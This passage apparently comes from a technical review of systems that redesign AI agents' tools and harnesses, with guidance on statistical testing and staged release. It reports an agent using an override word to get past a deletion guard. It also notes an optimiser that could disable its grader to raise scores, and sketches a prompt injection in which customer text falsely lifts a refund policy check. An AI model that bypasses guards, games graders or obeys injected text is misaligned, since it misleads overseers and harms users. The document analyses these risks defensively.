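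Ravichandran and colleagues also tested AT-AT on coding, where it edited only the descriptions of the file and search tools in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. For TBLite, a lighter alternative to the benchmark TerminalBench-2, AT-AT added that the search tool returns at most 100 matches and explained how to narrow a search that reaches the limit. The share of held-out attempts that succeeded rose from 75.6% to 77.2% on TBLite and from 49.3% to 51.4% on TerminalBench-2. These differences are small, and the researchers report no significance tests.

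### What the redesign cost

Producing the new tools cost $2.78 for Airline, $1.93 for Retail and $10.69 for Telecom. Testing them cost far more. A simulated Telecom conversation cost about 10 cents, so running 30 trials of 40 tasks with each of the two toolsets cost about $240, more than 20 times as much as producing the Telecom tools. A team that budgets only for the optimiser will not have good evidence that the new tools work.

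The effect on running costs is harder to judge. With AT-AT's tools, the cost of an Airline conversation rose by a statistically significant 9%, while the changes in Retail and Telecom were not significant. Ravichandran and colleagues also tested GEPA, a general prompt optimiser, and its results cast doubt on all the cost figures. In Retail, GEPA returned the original tools unchanged, yet the measured cost of a conversation rose by 13%, which was also statistically significant.

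Tools that haven't changed can't have caused the increase. The researchers mention prompt caching, a discount that model companies give on repeated input, as one reason costs vary. A run that receives fewer discounts costs more even if the agent does the same work. The claim that AT-AT's tools are cheaper to use than those of rival optimisers is therefore weakly supported. Counting tokens, with cached and uncached input listed separately, would give a clearer comparison.

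### Which parts of AT-AT matter

To find out what produced the gains, Ravichandran and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 52.17% | 77.00% | 29.50% |
| Full AT-AT | 59.17% | 74.67% | 36.75% |
| No traces | 50.33% | 75.42% | 30.42% |
| Edits to descriptions only | 51.33% | 74.08% | 31.17% |
| One request to a model in place of a coding agent | 52.50% | 74.92% | 30.50% |
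| Short extracts only, and no instruction to generalise | 51.33% | 75.75% | 26.92% |

None of the reduced versions differed significantly from the original tools. The result without traces makes sense, because source code alone doesn't show where agents go wrong. The last row suggests that extracts of 4,000 characters are not enough either. But that version also lacked the instruction to generalise, so the lack of full traces may not fully explain its result.

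The evidence on whether an optimiser has to change code is mixed. The row for descriptions alone suggests that it does. However, that version also received no extracts in its first message, although it could open the full traces. More importantly, another optimiser, ToolObserver, did well in Telecom by rewriting only descriptions. The choice of rewriting model made a large difference to both systems.

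| Model used by the optimiser | Telecom with AT-AT | Telecom with ToolObserver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.75% | 31.67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.58% | 40.50% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.42% | 37.67% |

All of these results except ToolObserver's with Claude Opus 4.7 are significant gains over 29.50%. Better descriptions alone can evidently help a lot in Telecom, and with Kimi K3 the two systems did almost equally well. The benchmark results therefore don't show how much of AT-AT's gain came from its code changes.

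The best model in one domain wasn't the best in another. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the largest gain in Telecom, but its Airline tools scored 47.33%, which was not significantly below the original 52.17%. Each combination of optimiser and model produced only one toolset per domain, and a second run might have produced different edits and a different score. More trials with the first toolset wouldn't measure that variation, so comparing optimisers requires running each of them several times.

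### One set of tools for five agents

The tools in the main test served a single agent, while the formula averages over many. Another test matched the formula more closely. AT-AT learned from the traces of five models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Inkling, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2), which then used the revised tools on held-out tasks.

Average success rose from 58.00% to 59.67% in Airline and from 73.83% to 76.42% in Retail, but fell from 41.42% to 40.67% in Telecom. None of these changes was significant. The averages don't show whether some models gained while others lost.

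This is a serious gap in the case for AT-AT, because providers of shared tools are its intended users. The Telecom result shows only that an optimiser can improve tools for an agent whose traces it has read, not that the same edits will help the many other agents that call those tools. In the five-agent test, AT-AT again started without extracts in its first message and produced only one toolset per domain, so a better result may be possible. Until there is one, a provider should test each important agent separately.

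### Why Retail did not improve

In the main test, where Claude Opus 4.7 did the editing, no optimiser improved the Retail tools. The resulting toolsets scored between 74.08% and 76.08%, slightly below the original 77.00%. GEPA left the tools unchanged and they still scored 76.08%, so a drop of about a point can occur by chance. The other toolsets scored at most two points below that. When other models did the editing, the best score was 77.50%, from ToolObserver with Kimi K3, and that gain was not significant.

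A language model then audited 24 failed runs from each domain to find the causes. In most of the Retail failures, the tools had returned the necessary information but the agent had reasoned badly. Ravichandran and colleagues estimate that changes to tool code could address failures in 3.1% of all Retail runs, compared with 8.9% in Telecom.

The difference is mostly due to the agent's failure rate, which was 23% in Retail and 70.5% in Telecom in the held-out tests. If the audited runs had similar rates, code changes could address about 13% of the failures in each domain, or roughly three of the 24 runs. Three runs are very little evidence for an estimate. AT-AT with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18 points in Telecom, so 8.9% is not a limit on what an optimiser can gain there.

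Still, a maintainer could do the audit with little effort before running an optimiser. If nearly all the failures in a sample are mistakes the agent made despite having clear and complete information, new tools are unlikely to help much.

### A loop that tests its own edits

AT-AT stops after one set of edits. A system that runs the agent again can keep the edits that work and undo the rest. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. It edits the whole harness, including the system prompt, the tools, a file of long-term memory and middleware (code that can run before or after a model or tool call). The starting harness had only one tool, which ran shell commands.

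Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. The coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions that came with the previous edits, and reverts edits that didn't work.
3. A second agent reads the traces for each task and writes a report on why the runs failed or succeeded. The system combines these reports into an overview.
4. A third agent, the optimiser, reads the overview and edits the harness. When it needs more detail, it can open a task's report or the original traces.
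5. For each edit, the optimiser records the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. It saves every edit separately, so that the system can undo one without losing the others.

The traces from one round contain millions of tokens, so the layers of reports are necessary. They let the optimiser start with a short document and still check any claim in it against the original record.

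One task shows how a tool changed over several rounds. The agent had to render a scene and save the image. In both runs, it produced a correct image, confirmed that it was correct, and then deleted the file while tidying up, so both failed. The optimiser added a rule against such cleaning to the prompt and a guard to the shell tool. Once a final check has passed, the guard blocks commands that would delete the files involved. Both runs succeeded in the next round.

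The agent could override the first guard by adding a special word to the command. In a later round, it set up a working web server, then used the override to delete the page that the server was supposed to show. The optimiser changed the guard to refuse such deletions outright, whereas the earlier prompt advice and overridable warning had left the final decision to the agent. Both runs of that task then passed.

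Preventing accidental deletion seems useful for any coding agent, but a guard against it can also block deletions the user wants, and the benchmark might not reveal that.

### Gains on familiar and new tasks

Lin and colleagues ran the loop for ten rounds over about 32 hours, with GPT-5.4 in all three roles. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%.

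These are the same tasks that supplied the traces for the edits. With two attempts at each task, the gain amounts to 13 more successes in 178 runs. The system also picked the best harness from all the rounds by its score on these tasks. Scores vary by chance, and the highest of several is likely to have benefited from luck, so 77.0% probably overstates how good the harness is even on this benchmark. The score rose unevenly, reaching 75.8% and then falling to 73.0% before its peak.

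SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 software repair tasks, is a better test because the loop had not used it. Success there rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks, but the agent used 12% fewer tokens. Most of the improvement in success therefore appears to be specific to the original tasks or tasks like them, while some of the improvement in efficiency carried over.

The edits were less specific to the model. Lin and colleagues gave the finished harness to three models from other companies and tested them on the same Terminal-Bench tasks. DeepSeek-v4-flash improved from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview from 36.5% to 41.6%. This is encouraging for shared tools, although the experiment didn't test new models on new tasks.

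Because the loop had changed several parts of the harness, Lin and colleagues also put each part into the original harness by itself.

| Harness | Success on Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% |
| All changes | 77.0% |

The new tools alone account for a gain of 3.3 points. By then the shell tool had grown to 1,364 lines of code and also showed the agent relevant requirements from files near each command. On the 30 hardest tasks, however, the harness with only the new tools scored 46.7%, down from 51.7%, because the guard led the agent to finish too early.

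The gains from the memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but all the changes together produced only 7.3. Several of the changes made the agent check its work before finishing, so together they used steps repeating the same check. A maintainer who approves edits one at a time could end up with similar duplication.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Lin and colleagues used the recorded predictions to measure how well the optimiser predicted the effects of its own edits. In the table, precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the optimiser had predicted.

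| Prediction | Precision | Recall | Precision of random guesses | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The optimiser was about five times as accurate as chance at predicting fixes, but only about twice as accurate as chance at predicting harm. Over nine rounds, it warned 43 times that a task might break, and five of those warnings were correct. Another 40 tasks broke without a warning.

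Neither prediction could be perfect, since the result of a task with two attempts per round can change by chance without any edits. But chance affects fixes and regressions alike, so it doesn't explain why the optimiser was so much worse at predicting regressions than fixes. A more likely reason is that the traces show what went wrong in failed runs, which is direct evidence of what to fix. They can't yet show how a new rule might harm runs that currently succeed.

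This weakens the rollback step. The system judges each edit by the tasks named in the edit's record, so an edit that fixes a named task and breaks an unnamed one can look like a success. The optimiser also receives the results for all tasks, so it may detect the damage later, but it then has to work out which of several edits was responsible. For the same reason, a maintainer checking a proposed edit should rerun all test tasks, not just those the optimiser predicts will change.

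### Optimisers that only rewrite descriptions

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolObserver, the system that did well in Telecom without code changes, in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*. They designed it for tools whose behaviour is undocumented or hard to describe, such as a search engine that works better for some subjects than others.

ToolObserver runs the agent on a set of training tasks and divides the traces into small batches. For each batch, a language model compares the runs with the correct answers and proposes new tool descriptions. A second pass merges the proposals and keeps only the advice that recurs across batches, so that one unusual run doesn't change a tool's description. The agent then tries the tasks again with the new descriptions, and the process repeats. ToolObserver can also revise the description of a tool that first appears in a user's task, using only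 that task and no correct answer.

In one test, agents saw what each function did but not its parameters. GPT-5 at first called the functions without arguments and never succeeded. With ToolObserver's descriptions, it succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 95% with the true documentation. The method suits this kind of fault well because an error after a call without arguments is strong evidence of what the description lacks.

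Subtler tool behaviour was harder to learn. In a chess test, GPT-5 had to choose among tools that specialised in different phases of the game. ToolObserver raised the share of times it chose the best tool from 23.5% to 40.1%, compared with 64.4% when GPT-5 had the true documentation. In a test of difficult web searches that included a general search tool, ToolObserver raised accuracy only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with true documentation. Hallinan and colleagues had removed the documentation on purpose, so tools with reasonable descriptions would probably gain less.

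DRAFT (Qu et al., 2025) makes up requests for each tool, observes the results and revises the tool's description. It needs no traces from users, but because it tests one tool at a time, it can miss problems that arise only when an agent uses several tools in sequence.

In the comparison on τ²-bench-verified, DRAFT lowered the Telecom success rate from 29.50% to 25.58%, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.0026). This is clear evidence that a plausible rewrite can make tools worse. It is not a fair test of DRAFT itself, because Ravichandran and colleagues used only its analysis and rewriting stages, once, on old traces. They also ran ToolObserver without its repeated trials. Both systems normally learn by trial and error, but they removed that step to give every optimiser the same evidence.

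ToolObserver was the most expensive optimiser even in this reduced form. With Claude Opus 4.7 it cost $49.12 in Telecom, compared with $10.69 for AT-AT, because it makes many separate model calls for the batches and the merging.

*DOCSCHISEL* (Ravichandran et al., 2026) starts from the finding that no fixed style of documentation works well for all agents. Which information helps depends on the task, the model and how the agent operates. The system therefore takes one agent, its tools and a set of tasks with known answers. It analyzes the agent's failed traces and edits individual fields of each tool's documentation, then reruns the agent and checks the edits for regressions.

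Tailoring the documentation suits an agent's owner but is awkward for a tool provider, who normally publishes one description for everybody. The provider could improve the shared description, and each owner could then adapt it with a component like the one Hasan and colleagues built, which replaces descriptions before the model reads them.

### Learning from traces to improve tools that have none

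A new tool has no traces, and privacy or safety rules may prevent a provider from collecting any. To address this, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Trace-Free+, to rewrite tool descriptions (*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*).

They first ran an agent on 2,189 multi-step requests for 991 tools. They then used the traces to write an improved description of each tool for the model to imitate. Early in training, most examples included a summary of the traces along with the old description and the list of parameters. As training went on, more examples left out the summary, so the model had to produce an equally good description without it. The idea is that tool descriptions tend to have the same kinds of gaps, and that a model that has seen the consequences of those gaps can fill them in for a tool it has never seen used.

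One example is a tool that finds the publication year of a scientific work. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation", which isn't the title of a publication. The tool's new description specified the work's full title as the input, and the agent then supplied *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent and tools not used in training, the share of requests in which every step succeeded changed as follows.

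| Test | Original descriptions | Rewritten by a model with general guidelines | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| Film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

The simple rewrite did slightly better on one-step requests, so a provider of a few simple tools may not need anything more. Trace-Free+ had its clearest advantage on the film database.

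In these tests the correct tool ran at each step even if the agent had picked the wrong one, so an early mistake didn't spoil later steps. The figures therefore measure how well the agent understood each tool, and an agent on its own would probably do worse. In a separate test without this help, Guo and colleagues added up to 150 irrelevant or similar tools to the agent's list. Success fell as the list grew, but less with the new descriptions.

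Guo and colleagues also trained a version without trace summaries. On StableToolBench, it scored 44.1% for requests with several steps, half a point below Trace-Free+. On the film database, it scored 57.7%, 17 points below Trace-Free+. Including the summaries in training seems to matter most when the new tools are unlike those used in training. Both versions were trained on descriptions that Guo and colleagues had written with the help of traces, so neither result shows how a model would perform without any evidence from traces.

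The main danger is that Trace-Free+ may invent rules. It correctly inferred that a tool's latitude parameter must lie between −90 and 90, but it could state a false limit in equally certain terms. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but have not measured how often it happens. A false limit may be hard to detect later, because an agent that follows it will avoid calls that would have worked, and calls that are never made produce no errors. If the tool's code is available, the provider can check each stated limit against it.

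### Choosing an optimiser

The six systems need different evidence, which largely determines who can use them.

| System | What it reads | What it edits | What it reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-AT | Old traces with scores, and the tools' code | Descriptions and code | Nothing |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | New traces each round, reports on them, and the results of earlier edits | The whole harness, including tools | The agent, on all tasks |
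| ToolObserver | New traces each round, with correct answers if available | Descriptions | The agent, on training tasks |
| DRAFT | Results of its own trial calls | Descriptions | The tools, on made-up requests |
| DocsChisel | One agent's failed traces, and tasks with known answers | Separate fields of the documentation | The agent |
| Trace-Free+ | The new tool's description and parameters | Descriptions | Nothing |

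A provider that receives traces from customers but can't run their agents could use AT-AT. ToolObserver and Agentic Harness Engineering require an agent that the team can run repeatedly and a safe copy of the tools, so that testing a new description doesn't, for example, issue real refunds. DRAFT also needs safe tools to call.

Every system that uses reference answers or scores depends on their accuracy. If the tests wrongly mark refusals as failures, the optimiser will search for changes that make the agent refuse less often.

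### Limits on what the optimiser can change

An optimiser that can edit anything might find ways to raise its score without improving the tools. Lin and colleagues therefore let theirs write only inside the folder that holds the harness. It can read the logs, but it can't change them, the program that grades the tasks or the model's settings. Otherwise it could disable the grader, switch to a stronger model or give the agent more time to reason. They caution that their safeguards against misuse are incomplete and describe the system as a research prototype.

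Restrictions on files don't control what the optimiser reads. Traces contain customers' messages and web page text, some of which could be written to look like instructions. Suppose a customer writes that the refund tool no longer requires a policy check. If the optimiser copied this into the tool's description, the edit would pass AT-AT's automatic check, because the file would still load. Every agent that uses the tool would then read the false statement.

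The experiments with AT-AT and Agentic Harness Engineering don't test for this, so they don't show how likely it is. A person who reviews each edit and the traces that prompted it before release could catch the problem. For AT-AT's changes to OpenCode, that would have meant reading a few new sentences in two text files for each benchmark. A shell tool of 1,364 lines would take much longer to review.

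## Testing a change before and after release

A change that looks like an improvement can make agents perform worse. GitHub replaced the search tools in Copilot code review, its agent for commenting on proposed code changes, with better-maintained ones from another of its products. In offline benchmarks, reviews then cost more and caught fewer problems, according to GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*.

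A careful release has six steps:

1. Build test tasks from real use, and set some aside before anyone edits the tool.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same held-out tasks, several times each.
3. Compare the results task by task, and work out whether chance could explain the difference.
4. Have a person review the edit.
5. Release the new version to a small, random share of traffic.
6. Watch outcomes, errors and costs, and go back to the old version if they get worse.

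### Tasks from real use

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. That is enough early on, when most changes have large effects. A mature tool needs more tasks, because the remaining improvements are smaller.

A task should leave the agent something to work out. In a good example from Anthropic's 2025 guide to writing tools, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent must find the relevant log entries and check whether other customers had the same problem. A weaker version tells the agent to search the payment logs for a particular event and customer number. An agent could pass this version even if the tool's description was confusing, because the request already gives the tool's arguments.

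Grading needs as much care as the tasks. Anthropic suggests that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passed, and that each task should have a reference solution to prove it is solvable. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

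Tests should also cover cases where the new behaviour would be wrong. If a maintainer rewrites a search tool's description to stop agents adding "2025" to every query, some test questions should need a year. Otherwise a description that stopped agents from ever using dates would pass every test.

Ravichandran and colleagues at Netflix sampled opening requests from two weeks of production traffic on three MCP servers and randomly split them into one set for redesign and one for testing. After AT-AT rewrote the tool descriptions, an agent attempted each test task once with the original descriptions and once with the rewritten ones, while a language model played the user.

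| Server | Held-out tasks | Passed, old | Passed, new | Tool errors, old | Tool errors, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 10 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Workplace messages | 5 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 37 |
| Engineering guidance | 11 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions also became 18 to 38% cheaper. The fall in errors on the messaging server is encouraging, but agents completed none of the server's five tasks with either version. Anthropic warns that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it in all of many trials. Five runs are far fewer than that, but it is still worth checking whether any agent could have completed these tasks.

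### Keeping some tasks back

A team should divide its data between redesign and testing by task, so that all runs of a task stay on the same side. If five runs of the same refund request are spread across both sides, a tool that fits that one request will look like a general improvement. Near-copies of a task cause the same problem, so the team might also keep all requests from one customer together. It could also redesign the tool using September's traces and test it on October's tasks, which is closer to how the tool will be used.

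The maintainer should still rerun the tasks that prompted the edit, to see whether the repair worked, but report those results separately.

Held-out tasks become a less reliable test each time a maintainer looks at the results, revises the tool and tests it again, because the tool fits those tasks a little better. Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the score. If five versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will on average be 2.3 points too high. Testing the chosen version on fresh tasks removes this bias.

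### How much scores vary by chance

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes one run as "one draw". In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

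Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and small differences grow. Two runs of one task were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "search for" a piece of code and the other with "check" the source. The first run searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

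The number of runs needed depends on the size of the improvement. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the standard formula is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *n* is the number of full benchmark runs for each version, *σ* is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and *δ* is the improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median *σ* of 1.5 points, which gives the middle column below. The last column assumes a benchmark of 40 similar tasks, where *σ* would be about 5.3 points because the score averages over fewer tasks.

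| Improvement | Runs per version, 500 tasks | Runs per version, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | About 440 |
| 2 points | 9 | About 110 |
| 5 points | 2 | 18 |
| 10 points | 1 | 5 |

A team with 40 tasks therefore has little hope of confirming a two-point gain.

Extra runs also can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Suppose that agents pass each task about half the time, and that a new tool's true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. With *N* tasks and *k* runs of each version per task, the standard error of the average gain is

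√((0.2² + 0.5/*k*) / *N*)

Running each of 20 tasks 30 times gives a standard error of 5.3 points. Spreading the same 600 runs over 40 tasks lowers it to 4.3 points. With only 20 tasks, the standard error would be 4.5 points even with unlimited runs, so a team that can find more tasks should usually do that before adding runs.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. One success in five may be enough for a coding assistant whose user can discard bad attempts, but for a refund tool, the share of tasks solved every time is more relevant.

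### A paired permutation test

Some tasks are much harder than others, so it is best to compare each task with itself. Suppose a team runs five held-out tasks ten times with each version of a tool and gets these pass rates:

| Task | Old tool | New tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

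The changes add up to +0.3, so the average gain is 0.3/5 = 0.06, or 6 points.

If the new tool had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, so each paired difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A paired permutation test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

Five tasks give 2⁵ = 32 assignments. Changing the sign of task D's zero has no effect, which leaves 16 different assignments for the other four tasks. Their totals are:

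| Total | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of assignments | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

For example, the total is +0.3 when task A is positive and exactly one of B, C and E is negative, which can happen in three ways. Of the 16 totals, 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 are 0.3 or more in size, so *p* = 8/16 = 0.5, meaning that a tool that made no difference would produce a result at least this large half the time.

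Five tasks are too few for this test, so the result doesn't prove that the new tool is useless. Even if all five had improved, two of the 32 assignments would have been as extreme, giving *p* = 0.0625. Six improvements out of six would give 0.031. Netflix's engineering guidance server went from 6 passes to 8. At best, two tasks improved and none got worse, which also gives *p* = 0.5.

With 40 tasks there are over a trillion possible assignments, so a program tries only a random sample. Ravichandran and colleagues did this for their benchmark tests.

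A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that an edit is harmless, which matters when the aim is to save money without lowering quality. On Netflix's developer tools server, the same number of tasks passed with both versions, but a separate score for answer content fell from 88.3% to 80.0%. With ten tasks, that drop could be chance or a real loss. A team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, then run enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

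### Noise in the test and noise in the optimiser

When Ravichandran and colleagues retested the Retail tools that GEPA had left unchanged, the tools scored 0.92 points lower, which is consistent with 11 fewer successes in 1,200 runs.

Teams can test the old version of a tool twice to see how much its score varies without any change. If the two scores differ by three points, a three-point gain for the new version isn't convincing. Alternating between the old and new versions during the test also helps. If a team runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Thursday, a slow server on Thursday could look like a fault in the new version.

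An optimiser may produce different edits each time it is run, which adds a separate source of variation. This matters to someone choosing an optimiser, but not to a maintainer who is only deciding whether to release a particular toolset. Suppose one optimiser's toolsets score 68%, 71% and 74% in three attempts, and another's only toolset scores 73%. The second optimiser beats the first one's average of 71%, but nobody can tell from a single attempt whether it was lucky.

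### Reviewing the edit

Good test results can't show why a tool improved, so a person should read the edit alongside the traces that prompted it. The reviewer should look for answers copied from the test tasks, claims that the code doesn't support, and any change in what the tool can do. An optimiser's own list of risks is not enough, since the optimiser in Agentic Harness Engineering predicted only a ninth of the tasks that its edits broke.

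The review must also be able to stop the release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change, from a gate that blocks the change. For a tool, the release system could block any version that lacks an approval. The approval should apply only to the exact files the team tested, so that a last-minute edit to the tool's description requires a new test.

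### Two live tests at GitHub

In November 2025, GitHub described how it had shortened the tool list of Copilot Chat, the coding assistant in the editor VS Code. The assistant had about 40 built-in tools. Using statistics on tool use and performance, GitHub kept 13 as a core set and put the rest into four groups that the model can open when needed.

In offline tests, the shorter tool list and a new method of selecting tools raised success rates by 2 to 5 percentage points on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified, with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the full list, the agent had ignored instructions and called unnecessary tools. In a live comparison, users with the shorter list waited an average of 190 milliseconds less for the first token and 400 milliseconds less for the complete response.

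The live result confirms that the assistant became faster, but GitHub reported no live success rate, so it is unclear whether the assistant also solved more tasks. GitHub also gave no sample sizes or error margins. A gain of 2 points could be due to chance if it came from single runs, although similar gains with two models make that less likely.

GitHub also measured how often the right tool was already visible when the model needed it. In benchmarks, this was 94.5% of the time with the new selection method and 69.0% with the fixed list. GitHub reported an improvement among real users too, with the software opening the right group in advance for 72% of tool calls in the Insiders version of the editor and 19% in the Stable version. But Insiders is an early-access version, and people who choose it may work differently from other users. The benchmark comparison is more reliable because it used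 the same tasks for each method.

GitHub used traces to find out why the better-maintained tools had made Copilot code reviews worse. The agent was browsing the whole project, guessing at file paths and reading long files. The tools' instructions came from a general coding assistant, for which wide exploration is often useful. GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the agent would start from the proposed change, search for something specific and read only the relevant lines. In production, the average review cost about 20% less than in a control group, and no quality measure was bad enough to stop the release.

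GitHub then tried similar instructions in its command-line assistant and saw no comparable gain. That agent does broader work and often has no particular change to start from.

### What live comparisons add

Live use includes requests that nobody thought to test, and it shows what people do with the agent's work. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company tracks whether developers give a comment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and whether they resolve the problem it raises before merging the change. Both signals are imperfect, because a busy developer may ignore a correct comment.

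Live comparisons can take days or weeks to reach significance, according to Anthropic. To detect a rise in success from 90% to 92% with the same error rates as in the earlier table, a team needs about 3,200 runs with each version. Rare harm takes longer to rule out than common failures. If a team sees no wrongful refunds in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none.

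### How live comparisons mislead

The simplest live test is to compare results before and after a release, but users can change in the meantime. Suppose that 80% of requests are easy and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are hard and succeed 50% of the time. Overall success is 82%. A new tool then raises both rates by 2 points, but in the same week a new customer sends many hard requests, so only 60% of all requests are easy. Overall success falls by 6 points, to 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 52 = 76%, even though the tool helped with both kinds of request.

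A model update that week can distort the comparison in the same way. Running the two versions at once and assigning users to them at random deals with both problems, because new customers and new models then affect the two groups about equally. The team should still compare the versions separately for each model, since the change may help one model and not another.

Random assignment works less well when agents share data. Suppose one agent uses the old refund tool and another uses the new one for the same customer. If the old tool fails to record a refund, the second agent may issue it again, and the error will be counted against the new tool. Agents can also compete for the same server, so a new tool that makes many more calls may slow down the old one and look faster by comparison. Anthropic found a similar problem in its offline tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks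 by reading files' change history from earlier trials. A team can start each offline trial from a clean copy, and in live use it can assign whole customers or organisations to one version. It should then count customers, not runs, as the independent cases.

An MCP provider also has to make sure that an agent gets a tool's description and code from the same version. Otherwise an agent might read the new description from one copy of the server and call the old code on another. Assigning each customer account to one version prevents this.

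### Releasing and rolling back

A team might give the new version to 1% of customers, then 10%, then half, and wait at each stage for enough runs to check the most serious risks. The team is best off writing down the conditions for returning to the old version before the release, for example "any refund to the wrong order" or "a success rate more than 2 percentage points below the old version's", because people who worked on the change may be tempted to explain away bad numbers afterward.

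Rolling back a change requires a working copy of the old description and code, and the old code must be able to handle any data the new version has stored. An agent in the middle of a conversation may have already read the new description, so the provider may need to let open conversations finish on the new version, unless that version is causing harm.

Rolling back a change restores the earlier version of the tool, but it doesn't undo what agents have already done with the new one. If they issued refunds by mistake, for example, somebody has to find and correct them. This is a reason to keep the first stage of a release very small for tools that spend money or delete data, and to test read-only changes more freely.

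### Repeated rounds of improvement

Most tools go through many rounds of changes, and a later edit can undo the benefit of an earlier one. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether optimisers could improve a coding agent twice. They compared GEPA, which edited only the prompt, Meta Harness, which uses a coding agent to edit the harness's code, and RELAI's optimiser, RELAI-VCL. All three researchers work for RELAI.

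In the first phase, each optimiser could run the agent 200 times while improving it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added ten new tasks and tested the improved agents on all 22 without further changes. In the second phase, each optimiser got another 200 runs to work on all 22 tasks. The agent used GPT-5.5 throughout, and each test ran every task twice. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

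| Version of the agent | First 12 tasks, after phase one | All 22 tasks, before phase two | All 22 tasks, after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 24 | 25 of 44 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 | 34 of 44 |

GEPA's gains did not carry over to the larger set of tasks. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and a reviewer could have noticed that much of it was lessons about particular tasks. GEPA did well again after the second phase, but by then it had worked on all 22 tasks and its prompt had 195 lines. Meta Harness made general repairs that carried over well, but its performance fell in the second phase. Only RELAI-VCL beat the original at every stage and improved again in the second phase.

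Wang and colleagues attribute this to a rule in RELAI-VCL's search that rejects any edit breaking a task the agent could already do. The other two optimisers had no such rule. The explanation is plausible, but the optimisers also differed in what they could edit and how they searched. A fairer test would run RELAI-VCL with and without the rule.

The numbers are also small. GEPA had only one fewer success than the original agent in 44 trials. If the researchers reused the earlier trials, subtracting the first column from the second gives the results on the ten new tasks alone. They probably did, because the result for RELAI-VCL is 13 of 20, which matches the 65% they report. The same subtraction gives 10 of 20 for the original agent, 7 for GEPA and 14 for Meta Harness, so Meta Harness did about as well as RELAI-VCL on tasks that no optimiser had seen.

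The last column can't show whether the second round of edits helped on unseen tasks, because none were left after the second phase. A better test would add a third group of tasks at the end and repeat the whole process several times with each optimiser.

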